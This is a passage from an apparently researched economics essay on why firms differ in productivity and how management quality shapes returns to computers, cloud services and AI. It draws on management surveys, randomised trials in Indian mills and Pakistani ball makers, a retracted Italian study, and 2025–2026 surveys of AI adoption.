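TFP is the output left unexplained after economists have counted the inputs, which is why Syverson calls it "in some ways a measure of our ignorance". Gaps in TFP between firms are unexplained in the same way. Suppose one insurance broker handles 50% more policies than another with the same staff, computers and office space. It may be better managed, have written its own quoting software that its competitor can't buy, or serve large companies whose renewals are simple. Or the other broker may be the only one in its town and have no reason to improve. The dispersion statistics would record the same gap in every case.

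If a more productive broker and a less productive one can both buy a better AI model, its effect on the gap between them depends on why the gap exists. If the first broker's advantage is its private software, a model that writes good quotes could eliminate that advantage. If its advantage is better management, the gap will probably widen. If the second broker has no competitors, it may not bother to buy the model.

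Andrews and colleagues found some evidence that barriers to competition widen the gap between leading and laggard firms. In ten service industries, including law, accounting, retail and transport, across 14 countries, the gap grew more where governments had done less to remove these barriers. They estimate that about 40% of the widening would not have happened if several of these industries had opened up as quickly as telecommunications did. In law and accounting, the gap grew 3.8% a year, and faster reform could have avoided 1.7 percentage points of that. To test whether struggling firms' lobbying for protection explained the result, the researchers used reforms in other countries to predict reforms at home. The estimated effect became larger but less precise.

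If that estimate is roughly right, many laggards could have improved but lacked a reason to. Low AI use in a sheltered industry could therefore reflect weak competition as easily as weak management or a model that isn't good enough. Telling these causes apart requires data on how each firm is run, which technology it uses, and what it produces.

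## Management surveys and the returns to earlier technologies

Economists use survey answers about how each firm is run to give it a score, then compare the score with the firm's technology and output. Two surveys supply most of the scores.

### How the surveys score firms

In the World Management Survey, interviewers telephone a manager and ask open questions such as "can you tell me how you promote your employees?" They keep asking for examples until they can judge what the firm really does, then score it from 1 to 5. On that question, a firm that promotes people by length of service gets a low score, and one that identifies its best workers and promotes them quickly gets a high score. The interviewers don't tell the manager that they are scoring the answers. The 2006 round, described in *Americans Do IT Better* (Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2012), had 18 questions and covered about 4,000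 firms in Europe, the United States and Asia.

The US Census Bureau instead uses a form, which manufacturing plants that receive it must fill in by law. Its 16 multiple-choice questions cover monitoring, targets and incentives. One asks how often the plant tracks its performance indicators, with answers from "never" to "hourly or more frequently". Each answer earns between 0 and 1, and the plant's score is the average, with a high score meaning structured management. Bloom, Brynjolfsson and colleagues developed the survey with the Bureau. Their paper *What Drives Differences in Management Practices?* (2019) covers about 35,000 plants in each of the 2010 and 2015 rounds. In 2010, 18% of plants scored at least 0.75 and 27% scored below 0.5.

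They then asked how much of the productivity gap between firms at the 90th and 10th percentiles these scores could account for. The calculation multiplies the gap in scores by the extra productivity that usually goes with a higher score, then divides by the actual gap in productivity. They repeated it for three other factors:

| Factor | Share of gap in output per worker | Share of gap in TFP |
|---|---|---|
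| Management score | 21.6% | 18.1% |
| Research and development per worker | 21.6% | 16.9% |
| Share of staff with a degree | 15.9% | 11.1% |
| Computer and software spending per worker | 12.0% | 7.5% |
| All four together | 44.1% | 32.5% |

Management accounts for about twice as much of the gap as spending on computers and software. The four factors overlap, so their separate shares add up to more than the share they explain together, which is less than half of the gap.

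About 500 plants filled in the 2010 form twice because of a clerical error, with a different person answering each time. Bloom and colleagues compared the two sets of answers and estimated that 45% of the variation in management scores was measurement error. Such error makes a real relationship look weaker, so management may matter more than the table suggests, although the other three measures also contain errors.

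A bigger problem is that success may cause good management. A successful plant can afford bonuses and tracking systems, and a growing one has more need for formal targets. Among plants in the same industry with similar equipment, materials and staff, a score 0.1 higher went with about 2% more output per worker. Within the same plants from 2010 to 2015, a rise of 0.1 went with only 0.8% more. Fixed advantages such as a good location can't explain the smaller figure, but a new boss or a large order could still have raised both the score and output. But noise in the scores distorts changes more than levels, so 0.8% may be too low.

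Two other results make it less likely that success alone explains high management scores. Plants with high scores in 2010 were less likely to close by 2015, and most of that difference remained after the researchers allowed for how productive the plants already were. The researchers also compared counties that won a large new plant, usually a multinational's, with counties that narrowly lost one. Management scores rose at existing plants in the winning counties, but only in industries that often hired managers from the newcomer's industry. Good practices therefore seem to spread partly through people who have worked with them, which is slower than buying software.

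### American owners and European computers

If management affects how well firms use technology, differently managed firms should get different returns from the same computers. The years after 1995 were a good test because European firms could buy the same computers as US firms at similar prices. Growth in US output per hour rose from 1.3% a year in 1980–1995 to 2.2% in 1995–2006, while in Europe it fell from 2.3% to 1.4%. Most of the difference came from industries that use computers heavily, such as retail and wholesale.

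The cause could have been conditions in the United States, such as tougher competition or lighter regulation, or the way American firms are run. To separate the two, Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen looked at American-owned businesses in Europe, using data on more than 11,000 British establishments from 1995 to 2003. In industries that used computers heavily, 10% more computer capital was associated with about 0.5% more output per worker in American-owned establishments, compared with about 0.1% in those with British or other foreign owners.

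American owners got no clear advantage from other inputs, such as machinery and materials. That counts against the idea that they merely charged higher prices or moved profits to Britain on paper, since either would have inflated the returns to every input.

Another possible explanation is that American firms bought British businesses that were already good with computers. To test this, the researchers studied establishments that changed hands. Before the takeover, those that Americans later bought got no more from their computers than the others did. They showed no clear gain in the first year afterwards but got significantly more after two to three years, as one would expect if the new owners needed time to reorganise. There were only 261 observations from before a takeover, and the before-and-after difference was only marginally significant.

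The British data didn't record how each business was run, so the researchers turned to 720 firms in seven European countries that had taken part in the management survey. They used the four questions about managing people, which cover hiring, promotion, rewards and dealing with poor performers. In their model, the percentage rise in output from 1% more computers is

α + σ × O

where O is the firm's people-management score, measured in standard deviations from the average. They estimated α at 0.143 and σ at 0.145. For a firm with an average score, 10% more computers per worker therefore went with about 1.4% more sales per worker. For a firm one standard deviation above average it was 2.9%, and for one the same distance below it was nothing.

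These estimated returns are probably too high, because most company accounts leave out spending on materials and the researchers couldn't allow for it. The difference in returns between well-run and badly run firms is more informative. Once the researchers accounted for that difference, the extra return for American owners fell by more than half and was no longer statistically significant. Scores for targets, monitoring and shop-floor operations made no significant difference to the returns from computers. However, the survey scored each firm only once, so the data can't show whether firms got more from their computers after improving their management.

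The researchers also estimated what this advantage was worth to the US economy. Computer capital was growing by about 22% a year, and each 1% increase brought American owners an extra return of 0.037%, which gives about 0.8 percentage points of additional growth a year. Industries that used computers heavily employed about half the workforce, so the effect on the whole economy was about 0.4 points. The growth gap with Europe was at least 0.8 points, so management could explain about half of it.

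This is good evidence that adoption capacity matters, but it also supports the view that technology and management each raise the returns to the other. American management had a strong reputation long before 1995, and a Marshall Plan mission praised it in 1947, but the surge came only after computer prices began to fall much faster in the mid-1990s. Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen suggest that the American surge may have ended because those price falls slowed after 2005. Cheap computers were not enough on their own either, since Europe had them too and saw no surge.

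### Computers in police departments

Police departments all do roughly the same job and don't sell anything, so price differences can't distort comparisons between them. Garicano and Heaton (2007), in *Information Technology, Organization, and Productivity in the Public Sector*, used surveys of US departments from 1987 to 2003. They measured computer use by how many of nine functions, such as dispatch and arrest records, a department had computerised. The average share rose from 11% to 64%. They measured performance by crime rates and clearance rates (arrests as a share of reported crimes).

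Police departments that computerised more did not clear more crimes or reduce crime, but they hired more staff, especially in technical support, and trained new officers for longer. The results were no better at the next survey, usually three years later, so a short learning period doesn't explain the lack of improvement.

Part of the problem was measurement. Departments that kept records on computers reported about 10% more offences, but no clear increase in homicides or car thefts, which police hear about anyway from victims' families and insurers. Computers had apparently made minor crimes easier to record, which made the police look less effective. Correcting for this brought the estimated effect on crime close to zero, but still did not show a benefit.

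Garicano and Heaton then looked at Compstat, a system that the New York Police Department introduced in 1994. It combined up-to-date crime maps with regular meetings at which commanders had to explain what they were doing about crime in their areas. The researchers counted a department as using a similar system if it had all five of these elements:

- computerised crime analysis
- a problem-solving approach to policing
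- the use of data to set priorities and evaluate officers
- officers assigned by area
- better-educated recruits

Departments with all five elements had a crime clearance rate 2.2 percentage points higher, an increase of a tenth relative to the average of about 22%. None of the elements had a noticeable effect without the others.

The result for computers alone is more reliable than the result for the package. Garicano and Heaton could follow the same departments over time to study computers, but they had to compare different departments to study the package, because the survey only began asking about most of these practices in 1997. Departments that adopted everything may simply have had better chiefs. Some answers were also inconsistent. Little Rock's police, for example, reported using one problem-solving method in 1997, 1999 and 2003 but not in 2000. The published version of the study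 (Garicano and Heaton, 2010) reached the same conclusion about computers and organisational change. A later study by RAND, the US research organisation, recommended collecting data on how police use their systems as well as which ones they buy.

Police departments also face no competitors. A retailer that spent heavily on computers and gained nothing would have a strong reason to change how it worked, so the police record may exaggerate how long private firms would tolerate technology that brought no benefit.

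### Which firms gained from digital tools

More recent software gives a similar picture, with one exception. Gal, Nicoletti and colleagues (2019), in *Digitalisation and Productivity*, an OECD working paper, studied firms with at least ten employees in 19 EU countries and Turkey between 2010 and 2015. They compared TFP growth at firms in industries where a technology was common with growth where it was rare. Two of the technologies were customer relationship software, which keeps track of dealings with customers, and enterprise resource planning, which joins purchasing, stock, finance and staff records in one system. The table shows how many percentage points of annual TFP growth went with an adoption rate 10 points higher:

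| Technology | Least productive quarter of firms | Most productive quarter |
|---|---|---|
| High-speed broadband | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| Customer relationship software | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Enterprise resource planning | no clear effect | 1.1 |
| Cloud computing | 1.2 | 0.9 |

Productive firms gained about twice as much as unproductive ones from the first two and were the only ones to gain clearly from the third. Skills also mattered, as the gain from broadband was more than a quarter smaller in industries with severe shortages of workers than in those with mild ones.

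These estimates are too large to take literally. If the relationship were causal, raising broadband adoption by 50 percentage points would add more than nine percentage points a year to TFP growth at the most productive firms. Industries that adopted heavily were probably doing well for other reasons too. Gal and colleagues checked for reverse causation by using earlier adoption rates. Only enterprise resource planning had enough years of data for this check, and the pattern for that technology held.

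Gal and colleagues also knew how many firms in an industry had a technology, but not which ones. They therefore could not separate three possible reasons why productive firms gained more: these firms were likelier to buy the software, they used it better, or their suppliers and customers had it too. The study is stronger evidence that digital tools widened the gap between firms than that less productive firms got less from the same tool.

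### The cloud exception

Cloud computing, which means renting storage, software and processing power over the internet, was the only technology in the study that helped the least productive firms most. It also helped the smallest firms most, while enterprise resource planning helped the largest most. Renting spares a small firm the fixed cost of buying servers and paying someone to maintain them, and Gal and colleagues suggest that cloud computing requires less reorganisation than the other tools. They also cite research by Nicholas Bloom and Nicola Pierri with similar findings for small US firms.

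The result for unproductive firms depends on how firms are grouped. When the researchers grouped them by both size and productivity, the most productive firms gained most from every technology, including the cloud.

Studies of individual businesses better support the idea that renting helps newcomers. Timothy DeStefano, Richard Kneller and Jonathan Timmis used the arrival of fibre broadband in different parts of Britain to isolate the effect of cloud services, and found that adopting them helped young firms grow. Wang Jin and Kristina McElheran studied US manufacturing plants and found that spending on rented IT services was associated with better survival and productivity among young plants. The British study gives stronger evidence of cause and effect, because a firm has little control over when fibre reaches its area.

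Young firms may benefit because they have no servers to replace and no old routines to change. If so, the cloud studies are better evidence about new firms than about established laggards, which employ far more people and would have to reorganise.

### Which precedent fits AI subscriptions

Firms pay for AI as they use it, much as they do for cloud computing. Some uses of AI are also like cloud computing in that they give small firms services they could not afford before and don't require anyone's job to change. For example, a small firm with no lawyer or programmer can ask a model to explain a clause in a lease or write a short script.

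Larger gains usually depend on reorganising work, as they did for the insurance broker whose drafting tool added no output until the spare staff moved to other steps. Such reorganisation is closer to installing enterprise resource planning or to what American owners did with computers in British shops. Those computers were also cheap and available to everyone, but equal access did not produce equal returns. Computers are therefore the better precedent for established firms, and the cloud is the better one for start-ups and simple tasks.

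If AI is like the cloud, small and young firms should gain quickly, but if it is like computers, well-managed firms should pull ahead after two or three years. Researchers can check whether well-managed firms do pull ahead by using surveys that cover both management and AI use.

Neither precedent settles how much a better model is worth, because these studies mostly measure whether a firm has a technology, or how much of it, rather than how good it is. They suggest that a well-run firm gets more from a given computer, but they don't show how much a badly run firm would have gained from a much better computer.

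Almost all of this evidence comes from firms and police departments that chose both their management and their technology, so their success could have led to both choices. The takeovers come closest to a change imposed from outside, but the American buyers still chose which businesses to buy. Ruling out reverse causation requires an experiment that changes management at randomly chosen firms and not at others.

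## Experiments that changed management and technology separately

The ideal experiment would randomly assign firms to receive help with management, new machines, both or neither. Comparing the four groups would show what each change is worth, how long the gains last, and whether machines do more for a better-run firm. A well-known study of post-war Italy seemed to come close to this, but its journal retracted it on 1 December 2026. That leaves two randomised trials, one that changed management in Indian textile mills and one that gave soccer-ball makers in Pakistan a free cutting tool.

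### The retracted Marshall Plan study

Giorcelli (2019), in *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers*, studied an American aid programme that, from 1952 to 1958, took Italian managers on training trips to US firms and supplied Italian companies with advanced American machines. According to the paper, an unexpected budget cut excluded some firms, creating a natural comparison group for those that took part.

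The paper reported that firms whose managers trained in America performed better for at least fifteen years. Firms that received machines also improved, but their gains levelled off. Training and machines each helped more in firms that had the other, as one would expect if technology and adoption capacity multiply each other's effects.

Giorcelli had written that the programme covered only five provinces and sent 1,275 managers to America. The economic historian Davide Cantoni checked the archives and, in a comment on the study (Cantoni 2026), reported that the programme was much smaller and showed no sign of a geographic limit. He could not locate the records of the firms that took part. Several images of 1950s documents that Giorcelli supplied in reply had features of digital typesetting.

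The journal hired a font specialist, who found digital-era text in nine of ten images and thought someone had probably replaced text in the tenth. The editor also looked for the originals of two images, and neither matched. Giorcelli contests the retraction, according to the Daily Bruin's *Economics journal retracts UCLA professor’s article, citing evidence authenticity issues* (2026).

The study is therefore no longer evidence that training outlasts machines or that the two reinforce each other, though it isn't evidence against those ideas either. The case that management and technology multiply each other's effects now depends more on comparisons such as the one between American-owned and other businesses in Britain, where ownership wasn't randomly assigned.

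### Consultants in Indian textile mills

The best experiment on management began near Mumbai in 2008, with 17 firms that wove cotton cloth in 28 plants. *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013) reported the first results. The firms were all family-owned and family-run, and they averaged about 270 employees, which put them among the largest 1% of Indian manufacturers. Faulty cloth was so common that 19% of factory workers spent their time checking and mending it.

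Before the trial, 93% of the plants that later got the full treatment recorded quality defects, but only 29% monitored them daily or by type, and none had a standard way to analyse the records and act on them.

The researchers randomly chose 11 firms to receive free consulting, and the other six served as controls. Consultants first spent a month studying plants in both groups, then gave each plant an analysis of its performance and a list of recommendations. For the control firms, the main help ended there. At the 11 treatment firms, the consultants spent four more months, about 15 days a month in each plant, putting 38 practices into use. These were routine in American, European and Japanese factories, and included:

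- keeping the factory floor tidy
- maintaining looms before they broke down
- logging defects by type and reviewing them every day
- paying bonuses for good performance

The trial therefore compared advice plus practical help with advice alone. Output at the treatment plants rose 9.4% relative to the control plants, and total factor productivity rose 16.6%. Defects fell by about half. The researchers estimated that each plant's annual profit rose by about $325,000, which on average doubled it.

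The firms got these gains largely from looms they already had, but the gains were small next to the productivity gap between India and the United States. Indian TFP is about 40% of the American level, according to *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials. If every Indian firm gained 16.6%, that figure would rise to about 47%.

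### What lasted

In 2017 the researchers went back to all 17 firms with the same consulting company. Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2018), in *Do Management Interventions Last?*, reported the share of the 38 practices each group was using:

| Plants | 2008 | 2011 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given advice and practical help | 25% | 60% | 46% |
| Given advice only | 28% | 40% | 32% |
| Other plants of the firms that got help | about 30% | 47% | 47% |

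The plants that got help had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted and taken up a few others. Before the visit, the consultants and researchers had recorded predictions of a steeper fall. The gap between the first two groups narrowed from 20 points to 14 in the raw figures. After adjusting for where each plant started, the researchers estimated the gap at about 20 points in both years.

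The practices spread between plants with the same owner, but hardly at all between firms. Directors copied the new routines into the third group of plants in the table, where the consultants never worked, and by 2017 those plants matched the ones that had received help. The researchers found no control firm that said it had learned from a treated one. Practices at more than 100 other plants around Mumbai did not change on average between 2008 and 2011.

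The most common reason treated plants dropped a practice was a new plant manager, which accounted for almost 60% of cases. Plants also dropped practices when directors became too busy, and sometimes because firms decided that a practice wasn't worth the trouble, which suggests that consultants can be wrong about what suits a business. Plants tended to abandon wall displays of written procedures and daily meetings about defects. No plant that adopted preventive maintenance or systematic recording of defects gave it up.

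The evidence on long-run productivity is weaker. The researchers could not afford to collect detailed output data again, so they counted looms per employee, since a worker can look after more looms when they break down less often. By 2017 this figure was 51% higher at treated firms than at control firms. The researchers used a survey of 113 local textile firms to convert that into output per worker, and estimated a gain of about 35%. They noted that this was close to what Giorcelli had found in Italy, but that comparison is no longer valid evidence.

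With only 17 firms, one or two unusual businesses could greatly change any of these estimates. The treated firms seem to have employed about a quarter fewer people than they otherwise would have, for example, but that could be chance. The differences in management practices and in looms per employee were statistically significant in tests designed for small samples. Treated firms also later chose to pay for more consulting, which suggests they found the free advice useful.

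### Why the owners had not done it already

If tidying a factory and reading its defect records could double profits, the owners had good reason to do both years earlier. The researchers think they didn't mainly because they lacked knowledge. Owners often had not heard of the less common practices, such as daily factory meetings or limits on stock. They knew about simpler ones, such as measuring defects, but did not believe that these would raise profits. J-PAL calls this evidence speculative, since it rests largely on what the owners told the consultants.

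Competition didn't solve the problem either. A well-run firm would normally expand and take customers from others, but these firms' growth was limited by their directors' time, and the directors all belonged to the owning family. When the researchers returned in 2017, one treated firm was closing because its owner had died and had no close male relative to take over. Hiring outsiders to run more plants would have eased the limit, so a lack of trust in outside managers probably played a part.

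Distrust also slowed the trial. Many directors were sceptical at first, so the consultants usually had to start with an easy change in one part of the factory. They moved on to harder changes, such as those affecting staff, only after the first ones had brought visible improvements. Results in their own factory persuaded owners more easily than a report did.

### A free tool that workers did not want

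The Pakistani study started with technology instead of management. Atkin et al. (2014) worked with soccer-ball makers in Sialkot. A standard ball has 20 hexagonal and 12 pentagonal panels, which workers stamp out of sheets of artificial leather with a metal die. Unlike the hexagons, the pentagons can't fit together without gaps, so some material always goes to waste. The researchers designed a die that packs the pentagons more tightly and gave it free to randomly selected firms.

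Almost every firm stood to gain, because the die saved material and cost them nothing. After 15 months, very few were using it.

The researchers suspected that the problem lay in how firms paid their workers. Most paid cutters by the piece. Suppose a cutter stamps 1,000 panels a day at one cent each, and the new die slows him by 10% while he gets used to it. His pay falls from $10 to $9. If the die saves $5 of material a day, the owner keeps all of it, and could make up the cutter's lost dollar and still be $4 better off. But the owner doesn't stamp panels and has to ask the cutter whether the die is any good, and some workers told their employers that it wasn't.

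To test this explanation, the researchers ran a second experiment among the firms that already had the die. At some of these firms, they offered one cutter and one printer about a month's wages if the workers could show the owner that they knew how to use the die. The payment was small for a firm, but it significantly raised adoption.

The main barrier here was misaligned incentives. Because the remedy both compensated the workers and gave the owner a working demonstration, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed to the effect. Few firms took part, and all of them made the same product in one city.

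Large firms can also be slow to adopt technology. Atkin et al. cite the economist Edwin Mansfield's finding that half of the major US iron and steel firms took more than ten years to adopt by-product coke ovens or continuous annealing lines. Eric Verhoogen, one of the researchers behind the soccer-ball study, argued in a talk (Verhoogen 2017) that firms often fail to learn. He said policymakers need to work out why, rather than assume, as governments often do, that a country that acquires a steel or car industry will learn automatically by producing things.

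### Which of these barriers AI lowers

AI needs little capital, but this may be less of an advantage than it seems, because equipment prices did not hold back the firms in either trial. The die was free, and most of the Indian practices required more attention than money.

AI should help most where firms lack knowledge, because a model can do some of what the consultants did. The Indian trial gives a rough idea of how far advice alone would go. Plants that received little more than an analysis and recommendations raised their use of the 38 practices by 12 percentage points, compared with 35 points for those that also got four months of practical help. By 2017, the advice-only plants had lost two thirds of their gain, while the others had lost 40%. A chatbot that answers questions is closer to advice alone, while an AI agent that sorts the defect log each morning, drafts the maintenance schedule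 and reminds the manager to act on it would be closer to practical help. Such an agent needs a more capable model.

An owner who has never heard of a management practice, or thinks it useless, won't ask a model how to introduce it. Firms may also overlook or dismiss uses of AI itself, so a trial that taught start-ups where to use AI is of particular interest.

Misaligned incentives could be harder to fix. The new die slowed workers down, whereas AI usually speeds them up, so a cutter paid by the piece would probably welcome it. But most office staff are on salaries, so working faster doesn't directly raise their pay. If an insurance broker's employees expect a good drafting tool to eliminate some of their jobs, they have a reason to call it unreliable, and the owner may have no other source of information. A better model doesn't remove this conflict and could worsen it by being able to do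 more of their work. The Pakistani result suggests that a cheap remedy might work, such as a bonus for showing what the tool can do, but a month's wages won't reassure someone who expects to lose their job.

Lack of trust is the barrier that a better model is most likely to reduce. If drafts are right more often, the broker's owner can check fewer of them and will see the benefit sooner. Results will often be harder to see in an office than in a textile mill, though, because an error in an insurance quote is harder to spot than an oil stain on cloth.

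The age of these industries matters less than it might appear. The 38 practices are basic, and many firms in rich countries already use most of them, so similar consulting there would probably produce smaller gains. But many American plants scored low for structured management, so weak management isn't confined to poor countries.

A larger gap is that neither trial measured how much the same firms would have gained from better technology. The Indian mills gained a great deal without replacing their looms, but nobody gave a comparison group modern looms to see whether it would gain more. The four-group experiment would be much cheaper to run with AI than with heavy machinery. Researchers could randomly assign firms a frontier model or an older one, and offer half of each group help reorganising their work.

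## Which firms use AI and what has changed in their output

Surveys are a weaker test than the four-group experiment because firms choose whether to use AI. But surveys cover whole economies, and some record how a firm is managed as well as whether it uses AI.

### How many firms use AI

Between November 2025 and January 2026, the US Census Bureau added detailed questions about AI to its regular survey of businesses. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) estimates from the answers that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function. Large firms were more likely to use it, so the rate was 32% when firms were weighted by number of employees. Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, it was 50% to 60%.

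About 57% of adopters used AI in three or fewer functions, most often sales and marketing, strategy, or IT. At 23% of firms, individual workers used it for their own tasks, mainly to write, analyse documents and look things up. Only 2% of firms had cut jobs because of it. Firms that used AI more broadly also performed better, but that may be because successful firms have more money and staff to spare for experiments.

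The share of firms using AI was 19.8% in late April 2026, according to *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), and had risen to about a quarter by December, according to Census figures reported by Fortune. Census figures from before November 2025 are not comparable, because the Bureau then asked only about AI used to produce goods or services. In October 2025, 10% of firms said they used it that way. In November, when the Bureau began asking about AI used in any business function, 17% said yes.

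Few of these firms seem to rely on open-weight models. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a review by Federal Reserve staff, cites data from the finance platform Ramp showing that less than 6% of the businesses it covers use services associated with open-weight models. The review suggests that Vercel's much higher figures reflect unusually sophisticated customers. Ordinary firms may therefore be using closed models out of habit or convenience, even where an open-weight model would do.

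Other surveys give much higher rates of AI use. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed workers in the United States and six European countries and analysed a survey of firms by Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 748 corporate finance executives. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

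| Source | Who answered | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, April 2026 | US businesses of all sizes | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 20% |
| Eurostat, early 2025 | EU firms with at least 10 staff | Any of eight listed AI technologies | 20% |
| Bick and colleagues, early 2026 | US workers | Generative AI for their job | 43% |
| Baslandze and colleagues, late 2025 | Finance executives | The firm invested in AI in 2025 | 59% |
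| Yotzov and colleagues, late 2025 | Senior executives in four countries | The firm currently uses AI | 69% |

Survey estimates of AI use differ partly because of how the question is worded. A manager who says the firm doesn't use AI may answer differently when shown a list that includes speech recognition or document-sorting software. The Census Bureau gives only a few examples and asks about the past two weeks, while Eurostat lists eight technologies and asks whether the firm uses any of them. Bick and colleagues estimated that about 34% of US firms would have counted as users in early 2025 under Eurostat's approach, twice the Census rate that November.

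The executive surveys also include many more large firms. About 30% of the American firms in the survey that Yotzov and colleagues used have at least 100 employees, compared with about 2% of all US firms. The researchers asked executives about their own use of AI before asking about the firm's, which may have led some to count a few personal queries as company use. The executives surveyed used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

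The lowest figures come from measures of deep use. Yu and colleagues had a language model score large companies from 1 to 5 based on the passages about AI in their annual reports. In 2025, 11% of S&P 500 companies had built AI deeply into their operations, and another 10% were using it in production and aiming for a financial return. The two groups together made up 5% in 2022. Technology companies accounted for two thirds of the combined group in 2025.

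### What holds the others back

Executives whose firms had not invested in AI blamed both the technology and their own firms. Baslandze and colleagues let them give several reasons:

| Reason for not investing in AI in 2025 | Share of non-investing firms |
|---|---|
| The technology is too immature | 42% |
| Staff lack training | 36% |
| Privacy concerns | 36% |
| Unsure what AI can do | 33% |
| Not applicable in the industry | 21% |
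| Too expensive | 18% |

The most common answer points to AI's capability as the limit, and the next most common points to firms' capacity to adopt it. Price mattered much less. But firms that have never used AI are poor judges of whether it is mature. The Indian mill owners also doubted that recording defects would be profitable until they saw it work in their own factories. Many of these firms were about to gain that experience with AI, since 85% of all the executives expected their firm to spend money on it in 2026, up from 59% the year before.

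The gap in AI use between the United States and Europe is better evidence, because access is almost the same in both. ChatGPT's standard subscription costs about $20 a month in the United States and €20 plus tax in Europe. Yet in early 2026, 43% of American workers used generative AI for their job, compared with 32% in the European countries that Bick and colleagues surveyed, where rates ranged from 26% in Italy to 36% in Britain. Americans also used it for 5.2% of all working hours, about twice the share in Britain and more than three times the share in Germany, France or Italy.

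Part of the gap in AI use between the US and Europe comes from differences in their workforces and firms. Graduates, younger workers and people in large firms or computing are more likely to use AI everywhere. Bick and colleagues calculated that differences in the mix of workers, industries and firm sizes accounted for 55% of the gap on average, or about 6 of 11 percentage points. These differences accounted for the whole gap in Sweden but none of it in Britain.

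They then asked workers whether their employer rewarded good performance, promoted on merit and dealt with poor performers. Similar questions about people management helped explain why American-owned businesses got more out of computers. A worker whose employer scored one standard deviation higher was 9.6 percentage points more likely to use AI. The United States had the highest average score of the seven countries.

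Well-managed firms seem to get more staff using AI by encouraging them and paying for the tools. Among workers who had received neither AI tools nor training, 47% used AI if their employer encouraged it and 10% if it did not. Neither training nor the management score made a difference after allowing for encouragement and tools. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Why Does AI Adoption Differ So Much across Countries?* (2026), differences in encouragement and in the mix of jobs together account for more than 95% of the gap in AI use with America in five of the six European countries studied.

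Better management would not necessarily close 95% of the gap. The calculation used encouragement rather than the management scores, and encouragement may result from use. Employers are more likely to promote a tool that their staff already find helpful, and a worker who uses AI every day is more likely to remember the boss recommending it. Each worker answered all the questions at the same time, so the survey can't show whether encouragement or use came first.

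### Management in 2020 and AI in 2023

The British study *More than just plug and play* (Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) matched firms' answers to an official management survey in 2020, before ChatGPT existed, with their use of AI in 2023. The kind of AI that most firms adopted after 2022 therefore can't have caused a good management score in 2020.

Among 1,292 firms of similar size, age, industry and region, those with a management score 0.1 higher (on a scale from 0 to 1) were about 2.6 percentage points more likely to use AI. A firm one standard deviation above the average management score was about 4 points more likely to use it, a modest difference given that just under a third of the sample did. Management, productivity, size, age, industry and region together explained only about 2% of the variation in adoption.

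Firms that tracked more performance indicators or set clearer targets in 2020 were more likely to use AI, while continuous improvement and employment practices had no clear effect. Coyle and colleagues suggest that a firm that already measures its work can tell whether an AI tool is helping. Firms with several sites were also more likely to use AI if headquarters did not make every decision about new products itself.

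Management scores did not predict the use of robots, specialised software or specialised equipment, and predicted cloud computing less than half as strongly as AI. If good management were only a sign that a firm is rich or ambitious, it should have predicted all of these. But the difference may only reflect timing. Three quarters of the wider group of firms already used cloud computing by 2023, so even badly managed firms had adopted it. AI may be as widespread in ten years, and management scores may then predict its use less strongly.

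The researchers also excluded firms that said AI was not applicable to their business, which made up half of those with records for both years. Some of these firms were probably right, but others may have been too badly managed to notice a use for it. If so, the true link with management is stronger than the estimate.

### What executives say has changed

Most executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues had seen no effect of AI on productivity by the end of 2025. Asked how AI had affected their firms over the previous three years, 89% reported no change in sales per employee, and more than 90% reported no change in employment.

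The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years, with about half of the gain coming from higher output (up 0.8%) and half from lower employment (down 0.7%). American executives expected a productivity gain of 2.25%. The average expected gain of 1.4% in three years is close to what Arnon forecasts for the whole period to 2035.

Researchers survey executives because they know their own firms' sales and staffing, but executives can't observe what sales would have been without AI. Ordinary changes in orders and prices would hide a 1% gain, and an executive who can't see an effect will probably report none. Executives' forecasts are weaker evidence than their reports of past effects, since forecasts may reflect news coverage as much as experience.

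Baslandze and colleagues measured the gain in two ways. They asked executives directly how much AI had raised output per worker. They also asked how much AI had changed revenue and how much it had changed employment, and subtracted one from the other. If AI raised revenue by 3% and staff numbers by 1%, for example, the implied gain is 2%. The averages were far apart:

| Gain in output per worker from AI | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
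|---|---|---|
| As executives reported it | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Implied by revenue and employment | 0.6% | 1.8% |

These averages combine a minority of firms that report gains of several per cent with a large majority that report none. On the revenue-based measure, at least three quarters of firms had no gain in 2025, which is not far from the nine in ten that Yotzov and colleagues found when they asked about sales. The two surveys therefore agree more closely than their headline figures suggest.

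Baslandze and colleagues think the two measures differ because staff work faster or better in one year and customers pay for the improvement in the next. In support, they note that executives reported almost the same gain for 2025 as the revenue-based gain they expected for 2026. But the 2026 figure is a forecast by the same executives, who may be optimistic in both figures.

Staff may also spend the time they save on tasks that bring in no money, or have nothing to do, as the insurance broker's drafters did when they finished early. Alternatively, competition may pass the gain to customers. If every broker can draft quotes in half the time and all of them cut their fees, clients are better off, but no broker's revenue per employee rises. Revenue would then understate AI's benefit to the economy.

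Revenue can overstate the increase in output. Gains were largest at firms that invested in AI to develop new products or reach more customers, and some of those customers probably came from competitors. An insurance broker with better marketing can sell more policies without raising the number sold nationally.

### A company that set out to double its output

Company records don't depend on people's guesses. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a batch of code changes that a developer submits for review before it joins the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

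The company reached its target in the tenth month. Its developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Conditions were favourable because the company paid for AI coding tools without limits and encouraged people to experiment, so He and colleagues treat the results as an upper bound for other firms.

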